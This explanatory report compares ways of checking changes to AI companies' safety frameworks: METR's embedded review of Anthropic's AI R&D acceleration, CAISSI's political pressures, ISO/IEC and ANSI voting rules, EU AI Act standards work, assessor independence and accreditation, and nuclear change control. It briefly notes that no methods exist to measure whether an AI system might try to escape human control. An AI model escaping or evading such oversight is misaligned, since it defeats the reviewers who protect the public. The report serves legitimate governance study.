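In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reported that Anthropic had given the team's six members company hardware, workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment staff. According to its headline, Anthropic had no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

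Working inside a company can also threaten an evaluator's independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists company-managed devices and activity logging among possible security measures, but warns that a developer could undermine that independence if it has too much control over the evaluator's access, notes or records. For example, an evaluator who keeps draft criticisms on a company laptop has to trust the company not to read them. The paper also suggests rotating evaluators, because those who share an office with the developer's staff for long enough tend to see them as colleagues.

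On November 5, METR published its first large assessment from inside Anthropic, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse the data. The assessment resembles the second assurance level in length and depth, although METR studied one question rather than the whole company.

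METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It based this partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

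Those figures are the public part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

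Anthropic's reason is fair. Describing how it speeds up model training would help its rivals do the same, and faster rivals are a safety problem as well as a commercial one. But Anthropic also benefits from secrecy, and it decides what counts as too sensitive.

A reader would struggle to check METR's conclusion, because the published analysis is consistent with both an acceleration of 1.1 times, which would hardly matter, and one of 2.9 times, which would be alarming. METR presumably favoured a figure near two partly because of evidence it could not show. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert might have read it differently, but no other expert outside the company can examine it.

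In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the redacted material included the analysis of bottlenecks, the factors that might stop the acceleration. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all, and suggested that Congress demand the full version. Brundage and colleagues propose making a similar arrangement routine, with redacted reports for the public and complete ones for the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators. A regulator with the complete report could at least judge whether the company had redacted more than necessary.

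### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's other report that day shows why access matters even when an evaluator can't publish everything. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

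Nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. The difference mattered because Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for a dramatic acceleration at a doubling. Someone who read only the public sentence would have thought the company was below the threshold, while someone who read the private version would have thought it might already be there. Rounding an uncertain measurement in its own favour lets a company weaken a standard without changing the text.

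METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. METR's report may have hastened that announcement, but the decision was Anthropic's, because METR has no power to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

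A reviewer that depended on Anthropic for money might not have challenged the August sentence. METR had also criticised the company earlier, in its review of the February risk report. It objected that a survey of how staff used the models provided little evidence about overall risk, because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

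Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check, because it isn't meaningfully independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw.

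Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published the two November reports. Those reports answer part of the criticism, because they show that any friendships did not stop METR from contradicting Anthropic on a sensitive point. The other two complaints still hold, because two and a half people cannot watch a company of Anthropic's size, and Anthropic could end their access. METR's staff know that a sufficiently unwelcome report might be their last from inside the company, even though Anthropic cannot fire them.

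In a personal essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, worries that talk of auditing and verification has run ahead of the science. Companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to verify, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She argues that experts cannot develop standards at all if they have to rely on private judgement and hidden evidence. Hidden evidence also makes it hard for outsiders to assess changes to a standard. When Anthropic next redefines its acceleration threshold, they will need to know what the old definition would have caught, and most of the best evidence on that is in the redacted part of METR's report.

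### CAISSI and the White House

A government tester can avoid both donations and company fees, but its staff still answer to superiors. The US centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI); until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Associated Press reported on November 8 that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). The sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there.

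CAISSI was already in a weak position. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Critics fear that the administration will politicise decisions about dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that someone may alter or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped such institutions would have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Informal reporting lines are particularly hard to guard against. A White House official could ask to see a report before anyone else does without breaking a rule about formal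 reporting lines, because the staff still answer to the Commerce Department on paper.

Others think the centre would benefit from being close to the president. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and White House interest might bring it more money and attention. Companies may also respond faster to the White House than to a small office in the Commerce Department. This argument has some force, because an understaffed tester can miss a danger even when nobody is pressuring it. But if the extra money depends on the officials who read the findings first, the centre would gain capacity but lose financial independence.

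There is little evidence of actual interference. The critics describe what could happen to a finding, and the two former officials described a request, not a changed report. The centre had also stopped publishing by August, apparently before the request, so the new arrangement can't fully explain its silence. Still, interference is hard to rule out without published assessments. According to the same news story, the government's car safety agency publishes its crash test data, so a buyer or a rival engineer can notice if a conclusion doesn't fit the results. Nobody can check an unpublished AI assessment in this way.

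CAISSI's reporting line could soon affect private evaluators too. Kalkar and colleagues describe a federal discussion draft from June 2026 that would give the centre the main role in licensing organisations that assess advanced models for catastrophic risk. If the draft became law and the White House directed the centre informally, a White House official might be able to influence which evaluators got a licence. Even an evaluator that took no money from AI companies would then have a reason to avoid offending the administration.

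### The same amendment before METR, CAISSI and a paid audit firm

The table compares METR, as it worked at Anthropic, with CAISSI and with an ordinary audit firm that a company chooses and pays.

| | METR | CAISSI | Company-paid audit firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can dismiss the reviewer? | The company can end METR's access but not its employees' jobs | The executive branch | The company can hire another firm |
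| Who pays? | Mostly donors; companies supply free tokens | The federal government | The company |
| What stakes does the reviewer have? | No company funding; some social ties to company staff | Budget and careers depend on the government of the day | Repeat business, and perhaps consulting work |
| What can the reviewer see? | Extensive internal data and interviews, by agreement | What companies share voluntarily | What the contract allows |
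| What can the reviewer publish? | Its main conclusions, with evidence subject to redaction | In principle its findings; it has stopped publishing | What the contract allows |
| Who verifies these answers? | No accreditor; METR publishes its own conflict policy | Congress can ask questions | No established accreditor for AI audits |

Suppose the invented company asks each of the three reviewers to review the head of product's earlier proposal, made after hackers had copied the weights through a contractor's laptop. The proposal would limit the hacking test to company-owned systems. Each reviewer works out that the new wording would turn a failed test into a pass, and writes this down.

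Under terms like those it had at Anthropic, METR could publish its conclusion that the new rule was weaker. The company could reasonably redact the account of the laptop because other thieves might copy the method, and METR could then say that its conclusion depended on redacted evidence. Readers would know that a reviewer without a financial stake objected, but they might not understand how serious the problem was. The company might also decline to host METR the following year.

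CAISSI's engineers could be as critical, and the company would have no control over their salaries. Their memo would go to the acting director and perhaps, informally, to the White House. An official there who thought the weights needed protection from foreign spies could call the chief executive and probably get the old wording back within a day. If the official cared more about an early release, the memo could stay unpublished, and the public wouldn't know it existed.

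A firm paid by an AI company to review a change to its safety standards would send its report to the company, and a board member who read it might well stop the change. But if the board ignored the report, an ordinary confidentiality clause would prevent the firm from publishing it. The partner in charge would also know that the company's head of product had a say in next year's contract. A careful partner would still include the objection, but might place it late in the report and describe it as an opportunity for improvement.

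The company can adopt the new wording in all three cases, because it has asked for a review without giving any of the reviewers the power to block the change. It could give METR that power by writing into its framework that the amendment takes effect only with METR's approval. METR would then have to decide whether to accept this role, since it would be helping to set the rules that it later assesses the company against.

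## Standards bodies: voting on changes and grading independence

An outside evaluator can block a change to an AI company's rules only if the company gives it that power, but in technical standards committees, outsiders have it from the start. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish standards on many subjects, including AI. Their voting members are national standards bodies, one per country, so a company that wants a looser standard has to persuade many of them.

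Standards bodies have also written scales for how independent a reviewer must be, and accreditation bodies check the firms that claim to meet such requirements.

### How ISO and IEC change a standard

ISO and IEC have shared a single set of procedures, the Directives, since October 5, 2026, the date announced by Rossi (2026), in *Upcoming publication of a single aligned edition of the ISO/IEC Directives*. Countries that commit to working on a committee's projects are its participating members, or P-members. The current Directives from ISO/IEC (2026) take a new standard through these stages:

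| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary (optional) | The committee explores an idea, for up to 24 months | A formal proposal |
| Proposal | P-members vote, normally over 12 weeks | Two-thirds of P-members voting, and four or five of them must supply experts |
| Preparatory | A working group writes a draft | Agreement within the group |
| Committee | Countries comment for 8 to 16 weeks | The chair judges that there is consensus |
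| Enquiry | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks | The two-part rule below |
| Approval | All national bodies vote on the final text over six weeks | The same two-part rule |
| Publication | ISO or IEC corrects errors and publishes | – |

The proposal ballot is for new standards. A committee can decide to revise an existing standard at any time, and it must review a first edition within five years. A decision to revise opens a new project, and the revised draft must then pass the later votes.

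A draft passes the enquiry and approval votes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against.

Suppose the invented company's thirty-day hacking test were an ISO/IEC standard, and the head of product's proposed wording, "through company-owned systems", had reached the enquiry stage. Thirty P-members vote, 21 in favour and 9 against. The change has more than the two-thirds support it needs (70 per cent), but it fails because more than a quarter of the votes (30 per cent) are against it.

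If only P-members vote, the limit on opposition is always harder to meet than the two-thirds requirement, because it takes 75 per cent support. The two-thirds requirement matters when other countries vote too. If the P-members split 12 to 8 in favour and another 20 countries vote in favour, only 8 of the 40 votes (20 per cent) are against. The draft still fails, because 60 per cent support among P-members is less than two-thirds. Countries that took no part in the work therefore can't get a draft approved when more than a third of the voting P-members oppose it.

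The count excludes abstentions and negative votes without technical comments. If two of the nine opponents give no technical reason, the result becomes 21 to 7, with exactly a quarter of the votes against, and the change passes. For its vote to count, an opponent therefore needs someone who can explain how a thief would use a contractor's laptop, and a small country's standards body may not have such a person.

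After a 21 to 9 result, the committee can also turn the failed draft into a Technical Specification, a less authoritative document that can still contain requirements. This needs approval from only two-thirds of the P-members voting, so the same 21 countries could approve it. But a Technical Specification must not conflict with an existing International Standard, so it couldn't cancel the original thirty-day test.

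The procedure makes last-minute edits difficult. The committee, enquiry and approval stages alone take at least 26 weeks of circulation and voting (8, 12 and 6 weeks respectively), and nobody can make technical changes to the final text once the approval vote has begun. The chair can omit the committee stage, and a draft that passes the enquiry without needing technical changes goes straight to publication. Even then, a company two weeks from a release couldn't change the rule in time. The same delay would apply to a stricter rule, which nine countries out of thirty could also block.

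Before the votes, much depends on the chair, who judges whether there is consensus. The committee's leaders must hear sustained, serious objections and try to resolve them, but the objectors have no veto. They can appeal, or hope that enough countries later vote against the draft.

Thirty votes may also represent fewer than thirty separate judgements. A multinational company can put employees on the national committees of several countries and have them all argue for the same edit. The final tally would show only that those countries agreed.

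### ANSI's limits on any one interest

The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards, looks at who sits on the committee. It accredits other organisations that write standards, and approves their work as American National Standards if they followed its *Essential Requirements*.

Under ANSI's criteria for balance, no interest category should make up more than a third of a committee working on safety standards, or a majority of a committee working on other standards. Typical categories are producers, users and people with a general interest. On a committee of thirty, AI developers could have at most ten seats if the standard concerned safety, and fifteen if it didn't. A bloc of ten would need support from people outside the industry to pass anything, but it could block a change that needed a large majority.

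Individual organisations write the cap into their own procedures. AARST (2026), which develops standards for radon testing and removal, says that no interest category "should constitute more than one-third" of a committee responsible for a standard. It also bars any individual or organisation from dominating the process.

The protection depends on how the organisation defines the categories. A committee could list AI developers, cloud providers and consultants separately, and give each a third of the seats. If the cloud providers owned shares in the developers and the consultants worked for those developers, the committee would meet the cap even though all its members had a stake in the same companies. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) found that balance has no generally accepted definition and that organisations apply it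 in very different ways.

Someone who thinks a committee broke the rules first appeals to the organisation that runs it. If that fails, they can appeal the standard's approval to ANSI's Board of Standards Review, and then to its Appeals Board. These bodies examine whether the process was fair, not whether the technical content is right. An engineer could win by showing that the committee ignored a written objection, but would probably lose by arguing that it considered the objection and reached a foolish conclusion.

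### The committee writing standards for the EU's AI Act

In June 2021 the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, called JTC 21. It is writing standards for the AI Act's requirements on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, while the EU's code of practice deals with general-purpose models. If a company follows one of JTC 21's standards, the authorities presume that it complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. This presumption begins only when the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

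National standards bodies appoint the committee's experts. CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards* reported more than 300 experts from 24 countries at a meeting in May 2025, alongside over 1,000 specialists from the national committees that follow the committee's work.

Employers usually pay for the time and travel of the experts they send, which favours organisations that can spare people for years. The EU partly offsets this with grants to four bodies that represent other interests. On average, the European Commission gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 to the environmental group ECOS and €366,000 to the trade union confederation ETUC. Small Business Standards received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. These sums have to cover standards in every field, and the Commission accepts that the cost and length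 of the process still make it hard for the four bodies to contribute.

Three of them are nevertheless quite prominent in JTC 21. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. But it is the national standards bodies that vote in the formal ballots.

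### Who the experts work for

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. The group said that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients.

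The Commission replied in February 2026. It cited a questionnaire from the inclusiveness task group, in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. It also argued that the work needs industry's technical knowledge and that companies, as the main users of the standards, could reasonably be expected to help write them.

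The questionnaire is some evidence against the claim of dominance, but it can't settle the dispute. An "independent" may be a consultant with AI companies as clients, and a count of experts doesn't measure how much time each can spend on the drafts. Outsiders also can't check the answers. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the Commission told the Ombudsman that it held no official figures. Under CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct, participants agree not to reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

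Such a rule can help people speak frankly, but it makes conflicts of interest very hard to spot. No one could apply ANSI's cap to a committee whose members' employers were unknown.

In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission's president that important questions about transparency remained (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). In her decision of November 25, she found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, case record, 2026). Two days later, her office announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

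### The Commission's power to withhold recognition

Seven Commission officials observe JTC 21's work without a vote. The Commission can't rewrite a standard's technical content, but the standard has legal effect only if the Commission decides to cite it.

If JTC 21 revised a cited standard in 2029 and dropped a difficult test, the national bodies could approve the new text, but companies that followed it would not gain the presumption of compliance until the Commission cited the new version. Two separate parties would therefore have to agree before the weaker text had legal force, which is more than any of the AI companies' frameworks or the laws about them require. The European Parliament or a member state can also object after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

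The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems, as unsuitable for the Act's requirement on quality management. It found that the standard and the Act differed fundamentally in their aims and their definitions of "risk". In February 2025, about a dozen officials also reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts and found problems with their structure, scope and level of detail.

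The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards are late or inadequate. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the Commission said it had no current plans to do this for AI but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. This fallback leaves a committee with less power to block standards by refusing to finish them. But if the Commission used it, the Commission would both write the text and judge whether it was good enough, with no vote by the national standards bodies.

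### Dropping a vote to save time

JTC 21 was supposed to finish in August 2025, but Euronews (2025) reported in April of that year that the work would run into 2026. A presentation in the register of the Council of the EU attributes the delay to the technical difficulty, the effort needed to reach consensus and the many experts new to writing standards.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted measures that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional and temporary. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed its enquiry vote, the organisations could publish it without the usual final vote, known as the Formal Vote. They would address comments from the enquiry in the next version.

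ISO and IEC also sometimes skip the final vote, but only when the draft needs no technical changes after the enquiry. JTC 21's shortcut allows publication even if countries have pointed out technical faults. A country might support a draft overall but notice that a definition leaves out an important group of systems. Normally it can vote yes at the enquiry, submit a correction, and vote no later if the committee ignores it. Under the shortcut, its yes may be its last vote before publication, and the faulty definition may stay in force until the committee finishes a revision. A cautious country would therefore have to vote against the whole draft at the enquiry.

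CEN and CENELEC replied that the working groups would still see each draft for final comments and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. Waiting would also have meant that companies had to meet the Act's requirements without agreed ways to show that they complied. Still, the boards' decision in effect exempted the late drafts from change control, and MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025) reported that several of the key people involved opposed it.

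The first finished standard, EN 18286 on quality management systems, apparently had its final vote anyway, so it provides little evidence of how well the shortcut works. The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) records a formal approval vote that closed on June 11, 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication at the end of July. The standard gained legal effect on October 14, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

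Companies now have longer to prepare. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, and the October 2026 update of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. The Commission also wants to speed up standards in other fields. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) described a plan to cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines.

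### How independent the assessor must be

Besides voting rules on who can change a standard, there are standards that specify who may judge whether a product or company meets one. Several of these require assessors to be more independent as the possible harm increases.

IEC 61508 covers electronic systems that keep machinery and industrial plants safe, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. Someone must assess whether the system will do its job. The 2010 edition sets the minimum independence of that assessor according to what could happen if the system failed:

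| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and other resources. Where the table offers a choice, the more independent option is appropriate if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developers have little experience with similar designs. All of these conditions apply to the most advanced AI models.

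IEC 61508 was not written for AI companies' safety frameworks. If it were applied to OpenAI's, it would call for an independent organisation, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people killed or gravely injured. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by the chief executive or a designee, would fall well short of that requirement. But the standard doesn't always require an outside firm. A large company may be able to use part of its own organisation if that part has separate management and resources, even if it ultimately answers to the same chief executive as the rest of the company.

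Carmakers use a related standard, ISO 26262, which grades hazards from A to D. A fault that could make the steering fail at speed would typically be a D. It has four levels of independence for the people who check safety work:

- **I0:** the check is recommended, and if it happens, someone other than the author must do it.
- **I1:** the check is compulsory, and someone other than the author must do it.
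- **I2:** the checker must also be outside the author's team and report to a different immediate boss.
- **I3:** the checker must be independent of the author's department in management, resources and authority to release the product.

For the overall assessment of a car system's safety, ISO 26262 recommends a check at I0 for hazards graded B and requires I2 for C and I3 for D. The initial analysis that grades each hazard gets an I3 review whatever the grade. This exception is sensible because an engineer who wrongly graded a steering fault as A could otherwise avoid most of the later checks. AI companies have the same problem when the people who want a change decide whether it is "minor", and they could solve it by having the most independent reviewer check the classification first.

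Even I3 doesn't require an outside organisation, so the reviewer and the author may still share a chief executive.

ISO/IEC 17020 covers bodies that inspect things such as lifts and pressure vessels, and sorts them by their relationship to what they inspect. In the 2012 edition, a type A body is independent of everyone involved. It can't design, make, supply, own, use or maintain the kind of item it inspects, or belong to a company that does. A type B body is a separate, identifiable part of a company and inspects only for that company. A type C body may belong to a company that makes such items and may also inspect for outside customers, but it must separate inspection from design and manufacture so that nobody inspects an item they designed or made.

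METR's separation from AI companies resembles that of a type A body. The Safety Advisory Group might struggle to qualify even as type B, because its members lead other parts of OpenAI. However, the classification doesn't cover funding, so a type A body can earn all its income from fees paid by the people whose lifts it inspects.

### Certifying how a company manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard the Commission found unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management rule, sets out how an organisation should manage its use or development of AI. Companies can pay a certifier to confirm they follow it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for those certifiers.

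It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which provides most of its protection against conflicts of interest. A certifier can't advise a client on setting up the management system it will later certify. An employee who has done such consulting for a client must stay out of that client's audits for at least two years. The certifier must also look for threats to its impartiality, including pressure from its owners and its sources of income. Someone who did not carry out the audit must make the final decision on the certificate, so an auditor who favors the client can't grant it alone.

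ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI. The auditing team must understand the technology and its risks, and the certifier must allow enough time for the size and complexity of the client's AI work. Without the time requirement, a certifier could offer a cheaper audit by sending one person for one day.

Unlike the White House accord, these rules would bar a firm from assessing controls it helped design. But they set no fixed limit on how much of a certifier's income may come from one client, and no fixed waiting period before an auditor can take a job with a former client.

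The certificate also confirms only that the company has and follows a process for identifying and treating risks, not that any particular model is safe. If the head of product raises a security threshold through the approved procedure and keeps good records, the company may well keep its certificate. The auditor could object if the company had skipped its risk assessment or made the change without planning it, but the company would not need the certifier's approval for the new threshold.

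### Following one certifier through accreditation

Anybody can set up a firm and sell certificates, so buyers rely on accreditation to tell good certifiers from bad ones. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, which must be a nonprofit and may not compete with those of other countries. The United States has several accreditation bodies that compete with each other.

Kalkar and colleagues found that accreditation is missing for AI evaluators, but it exists for certifiers of AI management systems. Management system certifiers have been accredited for decades, and ISO/IEC 42006 adapts that accreditation to AI.

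Suppose a European firm with forty employees and €4 million in annual income wants accreditation to certify AI companies. The accreditation body first asks for documents. The share register shows that an AI developer's investment fund owns 15 per cent of the firm. The accounts show that another developer pays the firm €1.2 million a year, or 30 per cent of its income. The staff declarations show that one auditor used to advise the second developer and another owns shares in it.

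The firm can fix some of this quite easily. It can keep the former adviser off the developer's audits for two years, and assign the shareholder to other clients. It can refuse to certify the developer whose fund owns part of the firm. The 30 per cent is harder to fix. No rule defines 30 per cent as too much, so the accreditation body has to judge whether the firm has dealt with the pressure. The firm might give the certification decision to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on that client. This would help, but everyone in the firm would still know what losing the client would cost.

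Assessors from the accreditation body then visit the office and read a sample of audit files. They check whether someone other than the auditors made the decisions, and how the firm handled complaints. They also watch the firm's auditors work at a client's offices. In these witnessed audits, the assessors don't take over, so they can see whether an auditor asks for the records of a failed test or accepts a manager's summary. If the auditor misses something important, the firm must explain why and correct the problem.

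People who did not assess the firm decide whether to accredit it. The accreditation body keeps checking the firm afterwards and can suspend, withdraw or narrow the scope of its accreditation if it breaks the rules. Suspension is a serious threat to a firm whose customers need accredited certificates, but less so where customers will accept any certificate that looks official.

Other accreditation bodies check the accreditor through peer evaluation. Typically every four years, a team from several countries examines its files and watches its assessors at work, including during witnessed audits. An accreditor that fails can lose international recognition, which would make certificates from the certifiers it accredits less useful abroad. The reviewers have relevant experience, work for other organisations, and know that the body they are judging may send someone to judge theirs.

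### What accreditation catches, and what it misses

This process is good at finding problems that leave evidence, such as an owner with an interest in the result, an unqualified auditor, a consulting contract with a client, or a certificate that the auditor approved alone.

Leniency is much harder to detect. An auditor who wants to keep a client can describe a serious failure as a minor one, or choose not to ask for a particular file, and either may look like ordinary professional judgement. If the firm carries out eighty audits a year, the assessors may witness only two of them, and the auditors know which ones are being observed.

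A client can deceive an honest auditor too. Poly Implant Prothèse, a French maker of breast implants, filled implants with cheap industrial silicone but passed years of announced audits of its quality system because its staff hid the evidence before the auditors came. Greater auditor independence alone would not have exposed the fraud, but an unannounced visit or a test of the finished implants might have.

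Accreditation excludes the worst certifiers, but the client still chooses and pays its certifier, so accreditation only partly addresses Kalkar and colleagues' objection to that arrangement. The certifier also pays fees to its accreditation body. This is less of a problem where one accreditation body has a national monopoly, because the certifier can't easily threaten to go elsewhere, but competing accreditation bodies have some of the same incentives as competing certifiers.

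A certifier that wants to change the impartiality rules in ISO/IEC 42006 or ISO/IEC 17021-1 has to get a revision through the national ballots, whereas the evaluators behind AEF-1 wrote their own standard. However, certifiers can sit on the national committees that help decide those votes, and they have more reason to attend than most people who rely on their certificates.

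## Nuclear plants: which changes the operator may approve alone

ISO and IEC put every revised standard to a vote of national bodies, which takes months. A nuclear plant could not run that way, because its operator is always replacing parts, rewriting procedures and updating the calculations that show the plant is safe. US operators screened about 475 changes per reactor per year, according to *NRC Oversight of Licensee’s Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process To Replace* (2014), a report by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) Office of the Inspector General. If the NRC, which licenses the plants, had to approve each change, plants would wait months for harmless repairs and NRC staff would have less time to review dangerous changes.

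Since 1962, the regulation 10 CFR 50.59 has let operators make some changes alone and required them to get the NRC's approval for others. The operator decides which changes need approval, using criteria the NRC set in advance.

### From screening to licence amendment

The operator compares each change with the plant's final safety analysis report, which it must keep up to date. The report describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents the plant must withstand, and the analysis showing that it would.

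In the first step, screening, the operator asks whether a change could adversely affect what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how staff control it, or the analysis showing that it works. Repainting an office couldn't, so it skips the second step. Only about five changes per reactor per year, roughly one in 95, reach that step.

That step is a written evaluation against eight criteria, listed in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* (2026), the government's online text of the regulation. The operator must obtain a licence amendment before making a change that would do any one of these things:

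1. Make an accident covered by the safety report more than minimally more frequent.
2. Make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction.
3. Make the consequences of an accident more than minimally worse.
4. Make the consequences of a malfunction more than minimally worse.
5. Create the possibility of a type of accident that the report doesn't cover.
6. Create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report doesn't cover.
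7. Exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material.
8. Depart from a method of analysis that the report uses to show the plant is safe.

Suppose an operator wants to replace two backup cooling pumps. If the new pumps fail to start twice as often as the old ones, the change probably meets the second criterion. If the new pumps are more reliable but share software that could stop both at once, the change may meet the sixth, because the safety report assumed that one pump would keep running. The operator then needs an amendment even though each pump is more reliable than the one it replaces.

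The eighth criterion covers calculation methods. An operator can adjust part of an approved method if the results are "conservative or essentially the same", and can switch to another method if the NRC has approved it for the intended application. Otherwise it needs an amendment, since an operator free to choose any method could look for one that gave the result it wanted.

The NRC has to examine any change that meets a criterion, even though the change may be safe. The operator also needs an amendment for any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence.

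The criteria were stricter until 1999, when the NRC added the allowance for minimal increases after years of disagreement with the industry over what the old wording meant. The Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry body whose guidance on the rule the NRC accepts, described the revision as giving operators more flexibility. Operators could now make some changes that had previously needed approval, so the revision was itself a weakening change, though it was argued in public.

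### Records and the plant's own reviewers

The operator must keep each written evaluation. At least every 24 months, it must send the NRC a brief description of the changes and a summary of each evaluation. It must keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and records of changes to procedures for five years.

These duties don't apply to changes that the operator screens out. The industry guidance advises plants to document why they screened a change out, but the regulation doesn't require it. The operator makes the most decisions at this first step and has to report the least, so this is where a risky change can most easily escape attention.

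Plants also have internal reviewers. At San Onofre in California, the quality assurance programme required a Nuclear Oversight Board to check whether evaluations were adequate. Its members could bring expertise and a fresh look, but the board reported to plant managers, who were also responsible for getting the work done. In this respect, the board resembled OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group more than an outside reviewer.

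### Approval only for reductions

Operators also make written promises about how they will run a plant, and 10 CFR 50.54 has a simpler test for changing them. Its main provisions are conditions of every reactor's operating licence. Under the text published by the NRC, an operator can revise its quality assurance programme without prior approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" in the version the NRC accepted. Under the current rules, collected in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities* (2026), an operator can likewise change its security and emergency plans if the change does not make the plan less effective.

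| What the operator wants to change | What it compares the change with | When it needs the NRC's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment, procedures or safety calculations | Updated safety analysis report | The change meets any of the eight criteria or alters the technical specifications |
| Quality assurance programme | The programme the NRC accepted | The change reduces a commitment |
| Security plan | The existing plan | The change makes the plan less effective |
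| Emergency plan | The existing plan | The change makes the plan less effective |

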